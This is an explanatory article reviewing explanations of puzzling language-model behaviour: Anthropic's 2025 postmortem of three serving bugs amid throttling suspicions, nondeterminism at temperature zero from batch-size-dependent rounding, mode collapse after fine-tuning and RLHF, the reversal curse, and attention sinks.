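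The examples may have done a little more than fix the format. Qwen3-235B already formatted its actions correctly, and its Belebele score still rose from 0.782 to 0.885 with two examples. The 81.3% in the top row also comes from only 299 replies, which may have been unusually easy ones, so it is a poor guide to how the model would have done on the rest. But the 1.7% score gave almost no information about GPT-OSS-120B's ability, and the apparent failure has largely been explained away. Once replies are scored, unreadable ones can't be distinguished from wrong answers, as with the responses that ran out of tokens in the tests of long outputs. Mukherjee and colleagues recommend publishing the share of unreadable replies beside every score, and leaving a model out of any ranking if that share is above roughly 20%.

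### Three bugs and a suspicion of throttling

In August 2025, a rumour like the earlier one about OpenAI began to circulate about Anthropic, that it was saving money at the expense of Claude's users. A company could do this by switching to a smaller model at busy times or by storing the model's numbers less precisely. Users reported worse answers from early August, and the reports became more frequent towards the end of the month.

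In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* confirmed users' reports that Claude's answers had got worse and attributed the decline to three separate bugs in the systems that run it. Anthropic denied ever lowering quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

| Bug | Models | Began | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests went to servers set up for very long texts | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | From 4 September |
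| Misconfigured servers inserted stray characters and errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | By 2 September |
| The most probable token sometimes vanished from the choices | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Late August | 4 to 12 September |

The second bug was the easiest to recognise, since it could put a Thai greeting in the middle of an English answer. The third affected how the chips identified the token with the highest probability. Some parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so the chips could get different results and drop that token. Engineers had put a workaround in place in December 2024. In August they corrected the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a fault in a faster, approximate way of finding the top tokens. Whether that fault appeared depended on the number of requests processed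 together and on whether debugging tools were switched on.

Anthropic gives the share of requests affected only for the first bug, which initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how servers shared work made the bug much more common, and the share peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

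The gap between 0.8% of requests and 30% of users is less surprising than it looks. If each message has a probability q of going astray, someone who sends m messages is affected at least once with probability

1 − (1 − q)^m

With q at 0.8%, 45 messages are enough to make this 30%. But the messages weren't independent, because once a conversation had reached the wrong server, its later messages tended to go there too. Some users therefore had a much worse experience while others noticed nothing, which helps explain why people argued about whether Claude had changed.

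Anthropic's tests had missed the problem. The company says the tests were too noisy and that Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so such mistakes may barely change a benchmark score. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

The throttling claim has been re-explained, but the evidence comes from the company under suspicion. Nobody outside Anthropic can check its statement that it never lowers quality to save computing power. Still, its post-mortem includes details that an excuse wouldn't need, including dates, affected models and a short program that reproduces the compiler fault. Anthropic also admits failures that it could have left out of a vaguer statement. The fixes tested the explanation to some extent, and Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), listed no ongoing issues on 12 September. Before-and-after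 scores for each fix would have been better evidence, but the post-mortem doesn't give any.

Similar complaints about Claude Code returned in the spring of 2026. Trend Reader's *Anthropic's Claude Code Postmortem* (2026) describes another post-mortem, which rejected the idea that the model had been secretly downgraded. But Trend Reader's account seems to confuse the new complaints with the bugs of August 2025, so it isn't a reliable guide to what went wrong the second time.

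### Different answers at temperature zero

To show that a model has changed, you need to know how much its answers vary when nothing has changed. Chen and colleagues measured this for GPT-3.5 on an opinion survey. Between March and June, 27% of its answers changed, while two runs of the same version differed on only 2.8% (March) or 7.0% (June). They set the temperature to 0.1, so a little randomness was expected, but answers vary even at a temperature of zero, where the model should always write the same text.

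The usual explanation starts with how computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010, so the order of addition affects the result. A graphics chip has many cores working in parallel, and according to this account they finish in an unpredictable order, so the sums come out slightly different each time. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after that token may differ too.

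A second account concerns mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. A server processes requests from many users in batches. If the server limits how many tokens an expert can take from one batch, tokens from other users' requests can fill that expert's quota, so that a token from one user's request goes to a different expert. The answer to that request would then depend on the other requests in the batch.

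Mukherjee and colleagues found evidence against this second account when they ran four models twice at temperature zero and compared the sequences of actions. Qwen3-235B, a mixture-of-experts model, was by far the least consistent, with an average difference of 32% between runs. Two models without experts differed by 9% and 14%. Expert routing looked like a convincing cause from those three models alone, but Llama-4-Maverick, which has 128 experts, differed by just 10%. They conclude that Llama refutes the hypothesis. That is a little strong, because servers can handle experts in different ways and routing might still matter for Qwen, but having experts clearly isn't enough to make a model erratic. The length of the action sequence was a much better predictor of inconsistency.

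Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested the first account by multiplying the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics chip. The result was the same every time, down to the last bit. The results of some operations do depend on which core finishes first, but language models normally don't use those operations to generate text. The account is therefore right about rounding but wrong about why the order of addition changes.

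The order of the additions depends on the batch size. With a large batch, each core can compute a whole sum by itself. With a small one, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and adds up the parts afterwards, which changes the rounding. The same batch always gives the same results, but users can't control how many other requests arrive at the same moment, so the variation looks random to them.

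The lab then tested this cause by removing it. It first asked a version of Qwen3-235B, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The researchers then rewrote the relevant operations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 new answers were identical. Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts model, so the result also shows that experts needn't cause any variation of their own, at least on the software the lab used.

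The new operations that make outputs consistent are slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the best version of these operations, so a company may reasonably prefer to leave the variation in.

Server load does change a chatbot's answers by changing the rounding errors, but a different rounding error has no particular tendency to make an answer worse, so this effect doesn't support the suspicion of throttling. Someone who asks the same question at a quiet time and a busy time may get two different answers of the same quality, and could easily mistake the difference for a decline.

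The variation behind the parallel-arithmetic account is real, but cores finishing in a random order don't cause it. The lab's test supported the batch-size account, because removing the effect of batch size removed all of the variation. That test covered one model and one question on a system whose hardware and software stayed the same. A commercial service may have other sources of variation. For example, Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, and even operations unaffected by batch size can round differently on different hardware.

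## Hypotheses that held: mode collapse, the reversal curse and attention sinks

In 2022, users noticed that a GPT-3 model gave nearly the same answer every time at settings that should have produced variety, a behaviour known as mode collapse. The usual explanation began with a mistake about how OpenAI had trained the model, but later tests partly supported it. The explanations for the reversal curse and attention sinks, both described in 2023, have held up better.

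### The favourite number that RLHF didn't cause

In *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), Janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI company Conjecture, compared the original GPT-3, davinci, with text-davinci-002, a later version that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. When asked "are bugs real?" at a temperature of 1, the tuned model kept replying that there was no one answer, and it often gave its next token a probability above 99%. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while the original model spread its picks fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42.

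Some people suggested that tuning had just had the same effect as lowering the temperature. If so, raising the temperature should have restored the variety. At 1.4 it made little difference, and at 1.9 the answers soon became nonsense. Janus also changed the wording partway through an answer and let the model continue, and it usually reached almost the same ending.

Janus blamed RLHF for the mode collapse and named it in the post's title. But OpenAI hadn't used RLHF to train text-davinci-002. It had used the same human feedback in a different way, apparently by fine-tuning the model on answers that people had rated highly. Janus had discussed behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people over several months, and none of them had pointed out the error.

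OpenAI did use RLHF for the next version, text-davinci-003. If Janus's explanation was right, that model should have collapsed too. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023) reports that text-davinci-003 didn't favour 97 and didn't differ consistently from the untuned model, davinci, across several prompts. Davinci even reproduced one of Janus's other examples, a story whose narrator keeps walking out. The post also gives a theoretical argument that RLHF should preserve variety, because developers usually penalise the model for straying far from its starting point.

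A commenter objected to the post's use of next-token uncertainty as the measure of mode collapse, because a model can word a sentence in many ways and still tell the same story. One earlier model trained with human feedback had steered its stories towards wedding parties, with many events along the way. The commenter also found that text-davinci-003 kept writing the same kind of cheerful, rhyming poem far more persistently than its predecessor.

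By this point Janus's original evidence no longer supported the hypothesis, and nobody could settle the question by comparing OpenAI's models because they differed in ways the company hadn't disclosed.

### One model before and after RLHF

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, ran the comparison that was missing. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a public model, to summarise Reddit posts, then applied RLHF to the result. If RLHF reduces variety, the second model should write more uniform summaries than the first. Each model wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at a temperature of 1. One of the measures was

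diversity of meaning = 1 − average similarity between two summaries

RLHF greatly lowered this score and the number of distinct phrases. A third measure, based on contradictions between summaries, showed no meaningful difference. Summaries of different posts also became somewhat more alike.

The researchers also used the reward model, which predicts people's preferences, to pick the best of 16 summaries by the fine-tuned model. This didn't make summaries of different posts more alike on the first two measures, so the reward model alone can't explain that part of the loss. Something about training the language model on its rewards must contribute.

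This is good evidence for summaries, but early tests on general instructions found no meaningful difference. Kirk and colleagues suspect that their measures don't suit long answers. When they strengthened the penalty for straying from the fine-tuned model, which could be expected to preserve variety, the summaries of each post became even less varied.

### Do raters prefer familiar text?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, proposed that part of the cause lies in the people who rate the answers. Psychologists have found that people like text that is familiar and easy to process. Raters should therefore tend to favour the more predictable of two equally correct answers. Zhang and colleagues assumed that

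reward = true quality + α × log(probability under a base model)

α is zero if raters have no preference for familiar text. The test compared 6,874 pairs of answers, with the same correctness rating within each pair, and used two base models to measure familiarity. The estimates of α were 0.57 ± 0.07 and 0.65 ± 0.07.

In theory, RLHF with this reward changes the probabilities of equally good answers to

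new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

and β is the strength of the penalty for straying from the original model. Suppose a base model knows three equally good jokes about coffee:

| | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (γ = 1) | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| γ = 2 | 66% | 24% | 11% |
| γ = 5 | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| γ = 10 | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.01% |

A slight preference among raters for the most familiar joke can thus lead to a model that tells almost no others. The measurements support the direction of this effect better than its size, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. Equally correct answers can also differ in clarity, and the clearer one may be more predictable. A stronger test would remove the preference for familiar text from the ratings, retrain the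 model and check whether variety returned.

Oddly, this account doesn't fit the example that started the discussion. It predicts that training will exaggerate the model's existing favourites, so a slight preference for 42 should have become a strong preference for 42, yet text-davinci-002 chose 97. (Davinci may be the wrong comparison, as commenters on the 2023 post said that text-davinci-002 came from another base model.)

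Zhang and colleagues also found a way around the collapse, which is to ask for five answers with their probabilities instead of one answer. When asked directly to name a US state, models kept returning a few, such as California and Texas. With the new prompt, the probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet gave were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. In creative writing, the method increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. This shows that tuned models keep much of their variety, but it doesn't test the raters' influence, since it changes only the prompt.

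### Variety lost before any preferences

If human preferences were the main cause, most of the variety should disappear at the training stage that uses them. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, checked this with Olmo 3, whose developer published a copy of the model after every stage. Two versions, Think and Instruct, were trained with the same sequence of methods but different data. The second stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The last stage rewarded answers that passed a check, so this isn't a test of RLHF in the usual sense.

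| Version | Change from fine-tuning | Change from DPO | Change from the last stage | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Last stage only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The figures are percentages of the base model's variety in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning caused the largest loss of variety in both versions. Think learned from examples written by only two other models, while Instruct's examples came from a wider range of sources. Instruct's fine-tuning started from the narrowed Think model and recovered some of the variety, which suggests that the choice of examples matters a great deal.

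Some of this loss of diversity is welcome, because it comes from the model giving fewer wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the drop remained on one set of coding problems and 83% on a test of following precise instructions. Their results also support the commenter who distrusted token-level measures. Think's stories were much more varied in wording than the base model's, but their score for diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

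Training examples can affect a model's output in surprisingly specific ways. Language models often write stories with a character named Elias and a lighthouse. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno that traced this pattern in one open model to 3,053 stories in its later training data.

Training a model towards a preference still narrows its answers if the training is strong enough. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models to favour one side of questions about cultural values, such as individualism against collectivism. They strengthened the training by running it for longer or by weakening the penalty for straying from the starting model. Supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO all made the favoured side dominant, including on topics outside the training data. After enough training, the models often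 failed to take the other side even when explicitly told to. Weakening the penalty made this worse, whereas strengthening it reduced variety in Kirk and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments measured different things, so there may be no simple rule about the penalty.

Not all models lose diversity, either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models produce outputs more varied than the data they are supposed to match, and that fine-tuning can correct both too little and too much variety.

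Mode collapse is real, and RLHF can cause it, as Janus thought, although Janus based that claim on a model that couldn't have provided evidence for it. Janus was only partly right about the cause, because ordinary fine-tuning can also cause mode collapse and sometimes accounts for most of the loss of diversity.

### Facts that work in only one direction

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) claimed that a model trained on "A is B" doesn't automatically learn "B is A". If a model has only seen a fact with the name before the description, then prompting it with the description should make the correct name no more likely than a random one. Even a small rise in the correct name's probability would have counted against the claim.

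To control what the models had seen, Berglund and colleagues invented people, such as Daphne Barrington, director of *A Journey Through Time*, and Uriah Hawthorne, composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) notes that pairing names and descriptions at random kept the facts from matching anything in the original training text. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first, each in 30 wordings. They also included 30 facts in both orders so that the model could learn that such statements can be reversed.

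| Order in the training text | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

These are exact-match scores for the largest model, and exact match can hide partial knowledge, as it did for arithmetic in the debate over emergent abilities. The researchers therefore also compared the probabilities the models gave to the correct name and to a random one. They fine-tuned models of four sizes three times each. The correct name was not significantly more likely than the random one in any of the 12 runs, and it was slightly less likely in 11 of them.

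"The Reversal Curse" found that the effect persisted after changing the training settings, switching to a Llama model and expanding the dataset to 40,000 examples. Other researchers soon found the same failure in models trained from scratch on invented facts, so fine-tuning wasn't the cause.

The reversal curse affects facts that a model has to recall from training. When the prompt contained "A is B", GPT-4 easily inferred that B is A, so the result doesn't mean that models can't recognize the two statements as equivalent.

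### Tom Cruise's mother

Berglund and colleagues also looked for the reversal curse in real knowledge. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named them correctly 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. Given the parent in these pairs, it named the child only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten tries counted as a success. For example, GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but couldn't name him when asked for her son.

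This test is more memorable than the one with invented people, but it is weaker evidence. The reverse test used only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the forward direction, so some drop was likely anyway. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about private individuals. To check for this, Berglund and colleagues tested Llama base models, which hadn't had such training, and these models were also much better at naming the parent than the child. But nobody outside the companies knew how often each order had appeared in the training text, and Berglund and colleagues call their conclusions from this test tentative.

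### What the training rewards

Berglund and colleagues offered only a brief sketch of the cause. When a model trains on "A is B", the part of its loss that comes from the description is

loss = −log P(B | A)

where P(B | A) is the probability it gives to B after reading A. Training therefore adjusts the model so that A brings B to mind, so to speak. A question in the reverse order depends on P(A | B), and nothing in the sentence gives the model practice at that. A person who learned the fact would store it in a form that works both ways, but the training algorithm only improves the prediction in front of it.

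If this is right, changing the training to make the model also predict A from B should remove the reversal curse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, which learns by filling in gaps in text. On one reversal test, GLM scored about 80% and Llama 0%. The two models differ in other ways, so a change to Llama itself is better evidence. A new fine-tuning method that altered Llama's training objective raised its accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

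*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) kept the training objective and changed the text. Its models trained on each passage both forwards and backwards, with names and similar phrases kept intact. A reversed sentence might begin "*A Journey Through Time* of director the is", and the model would have to predict "Daphne Barrington". These models did far better on reversal tasks than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computation. They also did better on standard tests than ordinary models trained on the same data, although in that comparison they had trained on every word twice.

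The claim held for the models researchers tested in 2023 and 2024. Its proposed cause held too, since two different changes that gave models practice in the other direction both helped. But the claim was always limited, because a model can avoid the problem if its training text states a fact in both orders, which is common for famous facts and less so for obscure ones. Developers now rewrite some web pages as questions and answers, which could supply missing reversals even if nobody intends to fix the curse. GPT-4's 33% is therefore a poor guide to how the leading models of 2026 perform.

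### Attention that has to go somewhere

Attention sinks are different, because the behaviour is inside the model and causes no visible trouble until someone tries to save memory. As a language model processes a token, its attention components, called heads, decide how much information to take from each token so far. A head gives each of those tokens a score x and converts the scores to weights with a formula called softmax:

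weight of token i = e^(xᵢ) / (e^(x₁) + e^(x₂) + … + e^(xₙ))

An attention head's weights always add up to one, so the head can't give every token a weight of zero, even when nothing in the text is relevant.

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that models send a surprisingly large share of their attention to the first few tokens, whatever those tokens are. Their explanation is that a head must assign its attention somewhere, even when no token is relevant. Every later token can attend to the first ones, so the model can learn to use them for this in any text.

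For example, suppose a head can see ten tokens, and the first has a score of 7 and the others 0. The first token gets 99.2% of the weight and each of the others gets 0.09%. If the first token carries little useful information, the head in effect does nothing. If the first token is deleted, the other nine must share the full weight, so each jumps to 11%, and the head passes on a lot of information that it had previously left out.

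Software can make this deletion. A model stores numbers for each token it has processed, so memory use grows as a conversation gets longer. One way to save memory is to keep only the numbers for the most recent tokens. If the model used attention only to find relevant text, losing the opening words of a long book should hardly affect its predictions many pages later.

Xiao and colleagues tried this with several models. The table gives perplexity (lower is better), with the same total number of tokens kept in both columns.

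| Model | Recent tokens only | First four tokens and recent ones |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 12.09 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 9.59 |

The damage varied widely between models, but keeping the first four tokens was enough to undo it. To test whether these tokens helped because the opening words of a text are especially informative, the researchers replaced them with four line breaks, which mean nothing. On one book, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 without the first tokens, 5.40 with the original four and 5.60 with the line breaks, so the tokens' position mattered far more than their meaning.

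The fix let models process texts of four million tokens without breaking down, but they couldn't use all of that text because the software kept only the first four tokens and the most recent ones.

### A token made for the purpose

Xiao and colleagues guessed that the models needed four tokens rather than one because the training texts had no consistent first token. They predicted that a model trained with the same special token at the start of every text would need only that token. To test this, they trained models with 160 million parameters. The ordinary model had a perplexity of 18.49 with the first token alone and 18.05 with the first two or more. The model trained with the special token had a perplexity of 18.01 with that token alone, and adding others did not improve it. The prediction was correct, though the ordinary model had little room to improve.

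A third model allowed a more direct test of the proposed cause. It used a version of softmax with an extra 1 in the denominator:

weight of token i = e^(xᵢ) / (1 + e^(x₁) + … + e^(xₙ))

With this formula the weights can add up to less than one, so a head can ignore everything. The model still needed the first tokens, which it shouldn't have if the usual constraint were the whole explanation. Its perplexity was 29,214 when the software kept none of them, 19.90 with one and 18.01 with four. Evidently, a model that can avoid the constraint doesn't always learn to rely on that option.

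### Letting a head stay silent

Two years later, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested a different way out. They left softmax alone, so the weights still added up to one, and put a gate after it:

new output = attention output × gate

The model calculates the gate's value, between 0 and 1, from the current token. When the value is close to 0, the head contributes almost nothing, whichever tokens it attends to. Qiu and colleagues expected the gate to reduce the sinks by filtering out irrelevant information.

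They trained versions of a model with 15 billion parameters, and the gate cut the average share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. More informative still were versions with a gate that was impaired in some way:

| Version | Attention on the first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.7% | 6.03 |
| Full gate | 4.8% | 5.76 |
| All heads share one gate | 30.1% | 5.80 |
| Gate takes no account of the text | 36.4% | 5.92 |
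| Gate can't go below 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.90 |

The gate in the last row adds much the same components as the full gate, but it can never close, and the sink is almost as large as with no gate at all. So the sinks disappeared when each head had another way to contribute nothing, not merely because the model had extra parts.

These results refine the original explanation. The weights added up to one in every version, so this constraint alone isn't enough to produce a large sink. The model must also lack a better way to silence a head. Qiu and colleagues cite other experiments in which replacing softmax with a function whose weights needn't add up to one also weakened the sinks.

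The experiments also counted against a rival idea from some researchers, who had connected sinks with the extremely large values that often occur alongside them inside the model. When Qiu and colleagues moved the gate to an earlier point in the calculation, the average peak value fell from 1,053 to 125, but the first token still received 29.7% of the attention. That is well below 46.7%, so sinks and large values may be related, but a model can evidently have sinks without such large values.

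The attention-sink explanation has held for both the attention on the first tokens and the breakdown when software deletes those tokens. It is less clear whether a model is better off without sinks. On a test of long texts, models with and without the gate scored almost the same at 32,000 tokens, 79.8 and 79.5. After the researchers extended both models to handle 128,000 tokens, the gated one scored 58.8 at that length and the other 31.7. Qiu and colleagues suggest that models that depend on sinks adapt badly to the extension, but they have no rigorous explanation for the difference.
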